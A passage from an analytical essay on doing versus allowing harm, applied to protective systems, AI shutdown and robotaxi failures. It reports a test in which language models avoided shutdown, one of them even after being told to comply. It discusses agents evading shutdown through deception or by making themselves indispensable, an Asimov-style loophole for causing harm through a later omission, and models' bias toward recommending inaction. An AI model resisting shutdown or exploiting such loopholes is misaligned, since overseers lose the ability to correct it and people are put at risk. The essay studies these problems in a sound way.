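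Defenders of the distinction reply that the bathtub cases show less than they seem to. Quinn thinks the distinction concerns what it takes to justify a choice, not how bad an unjustified one is. The police need less of a reason to enter your home than a neighbour does, but an unjustified police raid is at least as bad as an unjustified visit by a neighbour. A builder who lets a defence lapse out of spite could therefore be as blameworthy as a saboteur. Quinn also argues that unless people's right not to be harmed were stronger than their right to be helped, their bodies would belong to the community, which could use them whenever others stood to gain more than the victim would lose.

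The two sides would give the same advice on most decisions about protective systems. Idling an asteroid defence to save a little electricity is unjustified on all of these accounts. The two sides disagree when withdrawing the protection does some good, as in the hospital case. A consequentialist would compare the lives at stake, while someone who thinks the operator is doing harm would demand a much larger benefit before accepting the withdrawal.

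Kamm argues that reasons against doing harm that come from the victim's status apply equally to machines, but that reasons based on the agent's personal point of view may not apply to a machine without experiences. People are plausibly free to allow some harms because constant rescue work would take over their lives. An asteroid defence system has no life outside its work, so this reason doesn't justify its inaction. Woollard thinks the answer for people who design and use machines depends partly on norms and conventions that society hasn't yet established.

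### Asimov's falling weight

Even if doing harm is worse than allowing it, a rule that forbids only harmful acts has a loophole. Isaac Asimov used it in his 1947 story "Little Lost Robot". His robots normally obey a law that forbids them to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. At a research base, people briefly expose themselves to radiation for their work, and robots keep rushing in to rescue them, which destroys the robots. The makers therefore supply some robots that have only the first half of the law.

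The robot psychologist Susan Calvin describes how a modified robot could harm someone without breaking the rule. It could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it was fast enough to catch the weight in time. Dropping the weight would not break the rule, because the robot could still prevent any injury. The robot could then decide not to catch the weight and let it hit the person, because the rule no longer requires the robot to step in.

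The plan works because the rule applies to each step separately. If the robot will catch the weight with probability q, and a hit causes harm H, dropping the weight has an expected harm of (1 − q)H. Under the rule, q counts as 1 when the robot lets go, because the robot is able to catch the weight, and the later failure to catch it doesn't count because it is an omission.

An agent that follows the inaction policy can't carry out such a plan, because it never takes the first step, but an agent that acts only sometimes can. For example, an asteroid defence system might practise on a harmless asteroid by pushing it onto a path towards Earth, with a second push due a month later to send it away. If the system then chooses the no-op instead of the second push, it has broken no rule against harmful acts. Hubinger's definition of impact alignment, which requires that an agent take no actions we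 would judge bad, has the same gap if we count neither the practice push nor the no-op as a bad action.

Philosophers call a similar problem "letting yourself do harm". In one example, a woman poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn the man who will drink from it in the afternoon. If she stays silent, she lets her earlier act become a killing. According to Jason Hanna, most of us would think that she must warn him even if she could instead save five strangers from drowning, so her silence is worse than ordinary letting die. But if five people were about to drink the tea, she should not drive over someone lying in the road to warn them, even if she had no other way to reach them, so her silence is less serious than actively killing.

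This suggests that the defence has a stronger obligation to deflect an asteroid that it pushed towards Earth than one that came by itself. A designer could write that into the rule, or require the agent to judge each plan as a whole, including what the agent is likely to do later. Restoring the second half of Asimov's law would also close the loophole, but the robots would again rescue people who had chosen to take a small risk.

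### Omission bias in people

The preference for inaction may also be a psychological habit. "Omission bias" is the tendency to judge a harmful act as worse than an equally harmful omission. In six experiments reported in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) tried to keep intentions and outcomes the same, so that any remaining difference in judgment would come from the choice between acting and not acting.

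Their first experiment had 57 students. In one story, a tennis player named John is due to play Ivan, a better player who is allergic to cayenne pepper. In some endings, John recommends a salad dressing that contains it, and in others, Ivan orders the dressing himself and John says nothing. The students rated John's morality on a scale from 0 (not immoral) to −100. Of the 57, 37 (65%) rated each omission as less bad than the corresponding acts, and one student did the reverse. In a second story, about a witness who either lies to the police or stays silent, 68% made the same distinction. Among students who made a distinction, the average difference was about 28 points. Most of those who rated the omissions as less bad in the tennis story said that John did more to cause the outcome when he spoke.

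The students may have assumed that John's intentions were worse when he acted. Spranca and colleagues tested this with 36 people by making it clear that John was about to recommend the dressing when Ivan ordered it first. Of the 33 who agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings, 10 still rated the act as worse, and none rated the omission as worse. The bias remained, but in a much smaller share of people.

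In another experiment, 48 people judged a medical choice in which no one wished to harm anyone. An infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment would prevent this but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. A second version swapped the two risks. People rated each option from the point of view of a doctor, a patient and a public health official. Averaged over both versions, they rated inaction 16 points higher than treatment on a scale from −100 to 100. When treatment was safer, 13% of the comparisons still favoured inaction, but when inaction was safer, only 2% favoured treatment.

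Spranca and colleagues also included a case much like removing a safeguard. A neighbour's parked car has faulty brakes and starts to roll downhill. In one ending, an angry man fails to stop it with a rock. In another he moves a rock out of its path, and in a third he pushes a parked car himself. Of 27 people, 18 thought moving the rock was worse than failing to use one, and 9 thought pushing the car was worse than moving the rock. This result from a small sample fits Barry and Øverland's view that removing a barrier falls between doing and allowing, though two thirds of the group didn't rate pushing as worse than removing the barrier.

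Later work supports the main finding. *Omission bias* reports a preregistered experiment with 313 people that replicated one of the original studies, giving each person only one version of the story. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron used cases in which the situation changes unless someone acts, to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for keeping things as they are. People still preferred inaction, so they might be reluctant to intervene while a protective system is running down.

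### Omission bias in language models

Language models appear to have the same bias, sometimes more strongly. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When dilemmas set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models usually recommended inaction, and did so more than people. A second study with 490 people found the same result.

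The second study also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could change the advice even when the physical action stayed the same. A model that favours "no" will tend to advise inaction when asked "Should I switch the system off?" and action when asked "Should I leave it running?", so it can look cautious or reckless depending on the question. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models also showed both biases in more realistic situations, while the human participants did not.

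Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend will kill the deer only if the driver says to, and the model has to say whether the driver should. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model has to say whether the driver should stop the friend. Someone with a consistent view on whether the deer should die answers yes to one question and no to the other. Lee and colleagues count two noes as omission bias and two yeses as action bias.

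| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

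Within each family, the larger model showed less omission bias, but three pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Most of these models are small or several generations old. The bias persists in the five newer frontier models that Lee and colleagues also tested, which showed more of it on the selected dilemmas than on randomly chosen ones.

The percentages overstate how often the bias would appear in ordinary moral dilemmas. Lee and colleagues chose the 218 pairs because a language model reached opposite conclusions about them when it reasoned from different moral theories. On average, the eight models showed omission bias in about 30% of the selected pairs, compared with 17% in a random sample from the full set.

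The earlier study also helps to reveal a flaw in the test. The inactive answer is "no" in both versions of every pair, so a model that merely prefers the word "no" gets the same score as one that prefers inaction. To separate the two, the test would need some questions where "yes" is the inactive answer. Oh and Demberg (2025) give another reason for caution in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. They found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral judgements.

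Lee and colleagues tested four prompts that made the models reason first. Omission bias fell on average when a model thought step by step or stated a moral principle before it answered. It rose when a model gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, or considered the reverse situation. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model may favour inaction in its first answer and then produce reasons to support it. The two prompts that reduced the bias led to more consistent answers, but also to more cases in which a model recommended acting both times.

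### When preferring inaction is a mistake

Spranca and colleagues accept that it is often reasonable to distinguish acts from omissions, because people who do harm usually know more about the consequences and intend them more strongly than people who fail to prevent harm. The law also has grounds for treating the two differently. The researchers call a preference for inaction a bias only when these differences are absent, and they assume that acts and omissions are then morally equivalent. Foot and Quinn would reject that assumption, so calling the preference a bias in dilemmas like the one with the train, where helping one group harms another, means taking a side in the philosophical dispute.

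The medical case is harder to defend. A patient who refuses the treatment accepts a 20% risk of brain damage to avoid a 15% risk of the same damage. No one else's rights are involved, and the patient gains nothing except not having acted. The same is true when a model advises keeping a scheduled operation but would not have advised scheduling it for a patient in the same condition and with the same risks.

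An omission can be a sensible choice for someone who wants to avoid blame. *The omission strategy* argues that people choose harmful omissions over harmful acts because others condemn omissions less. An operator who suspects that the asteroid defence is idle may decide that reporting nothing is safer for their career than ordering a risky restart and being blamed if it fails, even though the city may be left undefended.

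Removing omission bias wouldn't necessarily produce good advice either. In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias of the eight models but the most action bias, and its answers were less consistent than those of two models with more omission bias. A model that always recommended inaction would advise against switching off a working asteroid defence, but also against switching on an idle one. A model that always recommended action would advise doing both, which would expose the city in the first case and protect it in the second.

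People can also prefer inaction because they are wrong about what would have happened without them. In another story from Spranca and colleagues, a soldier who wants to miss a radio message stays where he is and either leaves an antenna pointing the wrong way or blocks it by standing next to it. Of the 27 people asked, 14 thought that blocking it was worse, because the message would have got through if he had not been there. Those 14 would presumably excuse an idle asteroid defence system if the asteroid would have hit the city even without the system. But if the idle system replaced one that worked, the city would have been safe without it, so by the same standard they should not excuse it.

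## What makes it safe to stop a system

Operators sometimes have to switch off a protective system, for repairs or because it has gone wrong, whether that counts as doing harm or allowing it. Safety engineers prepare for this by working out in advance what condition a machine should be in once it stops.

### Safe states

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines a safe state as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk", where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. By this definition, a car in good working order is in a safe state while it is driving. Someone who wants to switch a system off needs a narrower kind of safe state, in which the system can stop and stay stopped without causing unacceptable harm.

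Many machines have an obvious safe state. A circular saw is dangerous because its blade turns, so cutting the power removes the danger. Pilz, which makes safety controls for machinery, describes the safe state of today's controls as one without power, in which all hazardous movement stops. Engineers call such a machine fail-safe. Electropedia, an international dictionary of electrical terms, defines *fail-safe* (2017) as able to enter or remain in a safe state after a failure.

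Other systems are dangerous when they stop. Instrumentation Tools' *What is Safe state ?*, a guide for the process industries, notes that some processes are safe only while they run, and that others must go through several stages before they can stop safely. The reactor pump from earlier must keep running because the core overheats without it.

Steering is another example, because one motor can stop safely only if another can still steer the car. Stolte and colleagues describe a car in which two electric motors, A and B, turn the wheels under electronic control. If motor A develops a fault, it stops producing force. Suppose the car needs 10 units of force to steer as specified. If motor B can supply all 10, the car steers as before, and the steering is "fail-operational". If B can supply only 6, but that is enough to drive safely, the steering is "fail-degraded". If B can't steer the car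 safely, the steering is "fail-unsafe", even though motor A shut down exactly as its designers intended.

In a partly automated car, the driver has the same role as motor B. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) explains that the driving system can go silent after a failure because the driver is supervising it. A highly automated car has no supervisor ready to take over, so it has to keep steering and braking after a fault until it reaches a safe state. Its designers therefore duplicate the steering and the brakes.

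The asteroid defence can be safely switched off in an ordinary week, as long as the crew can restart it. During a deflection, it has no safe state until the asteroid is certain to miss or someone else takes over.

### Cars that stop in the wrong place

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes a "minimal risk condition" for automated cars to reach when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. This is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The car might stop on the hard shoulder or in its own lane.

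Engineers disagree about whether this condition is a safe state. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) treats it as one and concludes that a car must be able to reach it despite any single fault. Stolte and colleagues argue that the condition may still carry more risk than people accept. For example, stopping just past a blind bend may be the least dangerous option available and still leave the car in serious danger.

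*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) takes the same view and examines what happens after the car stops. It lists nearly 30 reasons why a car might have to stop, including sensor faults, flash ice and interference by passengers. EU rules require the car to stay put until a self-check or a human operator confirms that the cause is gone. But Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for returning to traffic, and no rules at all for removing a car whose fault persists.

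On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Robotaxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports Waymo's explanation that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but occasionally send a request for a person to confirm that they should proceed. So many requests came in at once that the answers were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

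A backup that works on ordinary days can fail in an emergency. Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks for help once an hour and each answer takes one person half a minute. Nine people can keep up, but if a blackout makes each car ask ten times an hour, the company needs 84.

A stationary car is usually just a nuisance, but it can also delay an emergency response. At 5:46 that evening, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., apparently without telling the mayor at once. The pause ended new trips, but cars still on the streets had to pull over or drive back to base.

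GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that robotaxis stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day, that people had to remove about 60 cars by hand, and that one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. These figures are second-hand. The summary also credits the mayor with getting the service stopped, which fits poorly with his text messages.

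In an earlier crash in the same city, a robotaxi caused harm by moving. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which was run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), it then tried to pull over while she was underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. Cruise explained in a recall notice the following month that its software could make a car pull out of traffic after a collision when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise lost its permit because of the crash, which eventually led the company to cease operations, according to Cyprus Mail.

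Pulling over is a reasonable default after a minor collision because it clears the lane for other traffic, including fire engines. It was disastrous here because the car didn't detect the person trapped beneath it. A rule that cars must never move after a collision would have prevented the car from dragging her, but it would also leave cars blocking the road after even minor collisions. To choose well, the car or its operator needs information about what is underneath the car and who needs to get past.

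On 17 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that robotaxis had driven through construction zones. The danger came from cars that kept going, and the order covered only the roads where that had happened.

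The next day, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo paused its service there after several robotaxis got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before the pause, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. With fewer cars on the road, fewer could stop in a bad place. Waymo could reduce its fleet in advance because the storm was forecast, whereas the substation fire had given no warning.

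### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt analyze mathematically when an off switch protects people. In their model, an agent acts, a person decides whether to request a shutdown, and the agent then shuts down or continues. U measures how good the outcome is for the person, with 0 as neutral. Their central definition combines three conditions.

Obedience requires the agent to shut down itself and any other agents it has created whenever the person requests it. Vigilance requires the person to request shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect a better outcome from it than from letting the agent continue. The agent must make sure the person is vigilant, so it can't avoid shutdown by deceiving them or withholding what they need to know. Caution requires the expected value of U after a shutdown to be at least 0.

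Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all three conditions is beneficial, meaning that the expected value of U is at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, the person requests a shutdown and the agent obeys, so the person gets the value of shutdown. In every other situation, the person gets at least that value. Therefore

E[U] ≥ E[U after shutdown] ≥ 0.

The first inequality follows from obedience and vigilance, and the second is caution. Without caution, people are still guaranteed to do at least as well as if they had shut the agent down, but that guarantee helps little if shutdown means losing a city. Carey and Everitt include caution because an agent could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

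The asteroid defence fails the caution condition. Suppose the city's survival is worth 1 and its loss −99. If the crew switches the system off for a year in which the chance of an impact is 1 in 10,000, the expected value is 0.99, so the system is cautious. If astronomers have confirmed that an asteroid will hit unless the system deflects it, the value of switching it off is −99. Caution fails once the chance of an impact exceeds 1%, no matter how obedient the system is or how vigilant the crew is.

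The idle replacement from Pattern's objection fails the same condition.

| Condition | Working system during a deflection | Idle replacement with an asteroid approaching |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Met if the off switch works | Met only if the crew can cut the power directly |
| Vigilance | Met if the crew requests shutdown whenever that would be better | Met, because idling and being off are equally bad |
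| Caution | Not met | Not met |

Operators who request shutdown too often still count as vigilant. If they mistake a deflection for a malfunction and stop it, the city is destroyed even though the operators were vigilant and the system obedient, as defined.

Whether the system counts as cautious also depends on what the neutral level represents, just as the degree of catastrophe depends on the baseline. The system is cautious if 0 is the value of a city that never had a defence and has an asteroid approaching, but not if 0 is the value of the city with its previous defence still working.

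Carey and Everitt also consider an agent that shuts itself down whenever that would be better, without waiting for a request. This removes the need for constant supervision, but the guarantee still requires caution. Caution is hard to build in because it depends on what people value, which designers can't fully specify. Carey and Everitt suggest that impact penalties, such as attainable utility preservation, could help. But as we saw in the moving car example, these penalties help only if their reference action is safe.

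They add that switching a system off directly may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and ineffective if it has passed its work to other agents. They write that shutdown would ideally end the agent's influence and responsibly return control to the user.

### Plans that people can call off

An older idea applies a similar requirement to every stage of a plan. In the 2010s, Yudkowsky described "abortable plans" on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. People can call off such a plan partway through with little further impact. For example, an AI that built tiny self-copying machines would have to give them a quiet way to self-destruct that also worked on every copy.

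Suppose a town needs to replace a bridge. It can demolish the old bridge and build on the same site for $10 million, or build beside the old one for $13 million and demolish it afterwards. If the builders have to stop halfway, the first plan leaves the town without a bridge, which would cost it $40 million, while the second leaves the old bridge standing. The extra $3 million is worth paying if the chance of having to stop is above 7.5% (3/40). Someone who insists on plans that are safe to stop would pay it even if the chance were one in a thousand.

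Some tasks have no abortable plan. A surgeon can't safely stop halfway through a heart operation, so a planner that accepted only abortable plans would refuse to begin, even if the patient would otherwise die. Like an impact penalty with too high a weight, the requirement can therefore make a system do nothing when it should act.

The asteroid defence has both kinds of plan. A crew can call off a single fast interceptor until shortly before it hits the asteroid. But a slow push may move the predicted point of impact across the Earth's surface before moving it off the planet, so a crew that stops halfway could shift the impact from one city to another.

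Even the interceptor is abortable only in the sense that calling it off adds little to the harm that would have happened anyway. The asteroid would still hit, so a plan can be abortable at every stage without ever being safe for people to abort.

### Assumptions about the cost of stopping

Many studies of shutdown use situations in which stopping does almost no harm. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that does nothing is safe in their test environments. In one of them, a robot sometimes has to halt in a warehouse corridor to avoid colliding with workers, and nobody depends on it to keep moving.

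In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) discusses a more recent test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. Three models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of cases. When the researchers told the models to comply, the rate fell to 0% and 2% for two of them, but only to 72% for the third. Thorstad objects that the models weren't causing significant harm by continuing. Stopping would have done no harm either, beyond leaving a few problems unsolved, so the test doesn't show whether a model would handle a dangerous shutdown sensibly.

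Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, because people may want an agent to behave differently in different situations. He then focuses on agents whose own actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, which there is little reason to let continue. A protective system during an emergency is the opposite case, because shutting it down would lead to the catastrophe.

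One of the technical solutions that Thorstad criticises would be risky for an asteroid defence system. Carissa Cullen and colleagues train agents to be neutral about how long they run, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. In Thorstad's example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins it could collect in the extra steps. By the same reasoning, a neutral defence system that needed those three steps to finish a deflection would leave the city unprotected half the time. A designer could avoid this by having people control the button, but they would have to press it when the system needed more time.

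Conitzer initially assumes that "no harm" is done if a very capable AI shuts itself down without working on its other objective. He then asks whether people who have come to depend on the AI could return to earlier, less capable versions. They could if the damage from the shutdown isn't too immediate. But if some public discovery had shown the AI how to reach its shutdown button, the earlier versions might be able to reach theirs too, which would make them less useful as backups.

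Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the argument for an off switch assumes people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. They accept that these conditions often hold, for example when a model runs on known hardware. The conditions are harder to meet when several systems act together, or when other people and programs have already acted on a model's output.

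Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that an off switch works best as part of a wider plan that identifies what to stop, who can authorise the shutdown, how other components will respond, and which functions must continue by independent means. They also point out that a spare copy of an AI may keep a hospital running during a shutdown, but if the model itself is at fault, operators must stop the copy too. Their analysis is conceptual and doesn't measure how often shutdowns fail, though the San Francisco blackout illustrates several of its points.

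### Two laws about stopping AI

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can, as appropriate and proportionate, interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed this obligation to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include safety components in electricity and water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

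The Act doesn't define "safe state". Cutting the power is enough for a machine like the saw, but the provider of a system that balances an electricity grid would have to arrange for something else to balance the grid, or the button would halt the system in an unsafe state. Read this way, Article 14 requires more than a button, because the provider has to consider how stopping the system will affect its surroundings.

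California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut down a model promptly and completely, including its training and all copies and modified versions under their control. When shutting a model down, they would have had to consider, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. They would also have had to describe in advance the conditions under which they would do so.

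| | EU AI Act, Article 14 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| What people must be able to stop | A particular high-risk system | A very large model and its versions |
| Who would use the power | The people overseeing the system | The developer |
| Protection against a harmful stop | The system must halt in a safe state | The developer must consider disruption to infrastructure |
| Status | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Vetoed |

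SB 1047 was more explicit that a shutdown could do harm, but the EU rule requires more, because under SB 1047 a developer could consider the disruption and then cause it anyway. The EU rule also applies to the system where it is used, and someone there can find out what depends on it. The developer of a general model may not know that a water company relies on it. Newsom raised a related concern in his veto message, that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings.

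Neither text expressly requires a backup. Even if a water company's stop button meets its provider's specifications and a developer has carefully considered the company's needs, the company may have nobody left who can run the pumps by hand.

### Fallback, handover and authority

A protective system is safest to stop when tests have shown that a backup can do its work. In the earlier formula for the loss from replacing a system, a backup that works nine times out of ten removes 90% of the added risk, but without a test nobody knows how often the backup works. The test also has to resemble the emergency the backup is meant for. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles quoted by Cyprus Mail, argued after the blackout that regulators should demand some proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup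 remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure.

The backup also needs time to take over. Kröger and Brettin explain that before moving a stranded car, a remote operator has to understand the situation inside and outside it, make sure the original problem has gone, and plan a way back into traffic. The operator may be looking after several cars, and may have had little to do until the alarm. Kröger and Brettin expect mistakes under these conditions, and the case of the human backup in Tempe suggests the same.

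A shutdown procedure should therefore keep the old system running until its replacement has taken control, unless the harm the old system would do in the meantime outweighs the expected loss from stopping it early. Suppose a faulty asteroid defence causes 1 million dollars of damage a week, and its crew needs three weeks to prepare for manual launches. If stopping it immediately would create a 2% chance of losing a city worth 1 billion dollars, the expected loss is 20 million dollars, so the crew should accept 3 million in damage and wait. If no asteroid is near and the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is 1,000 dollars, so the crew should stop it immediately.

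Someone must also have the authority to make this decision and the information to make it well. During the blackout, according to GSMinfo, San Francisco's emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line. The dispatchers knew which streets the fire engines needed, but Waymo controlled the cars. Standards don't always specify who is responsible, even for a single vehicle. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that one standard makes the automated system responsible for reaching a minimal risk condition, while another does not assign that responsibility to anyone.

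The person who holds the key to the asteroid defence's off switch should know whether an asteroid is approaching. That person should also be able to refuse a routine shutdown until the crew has shown that it can launch the interceptor by hand.
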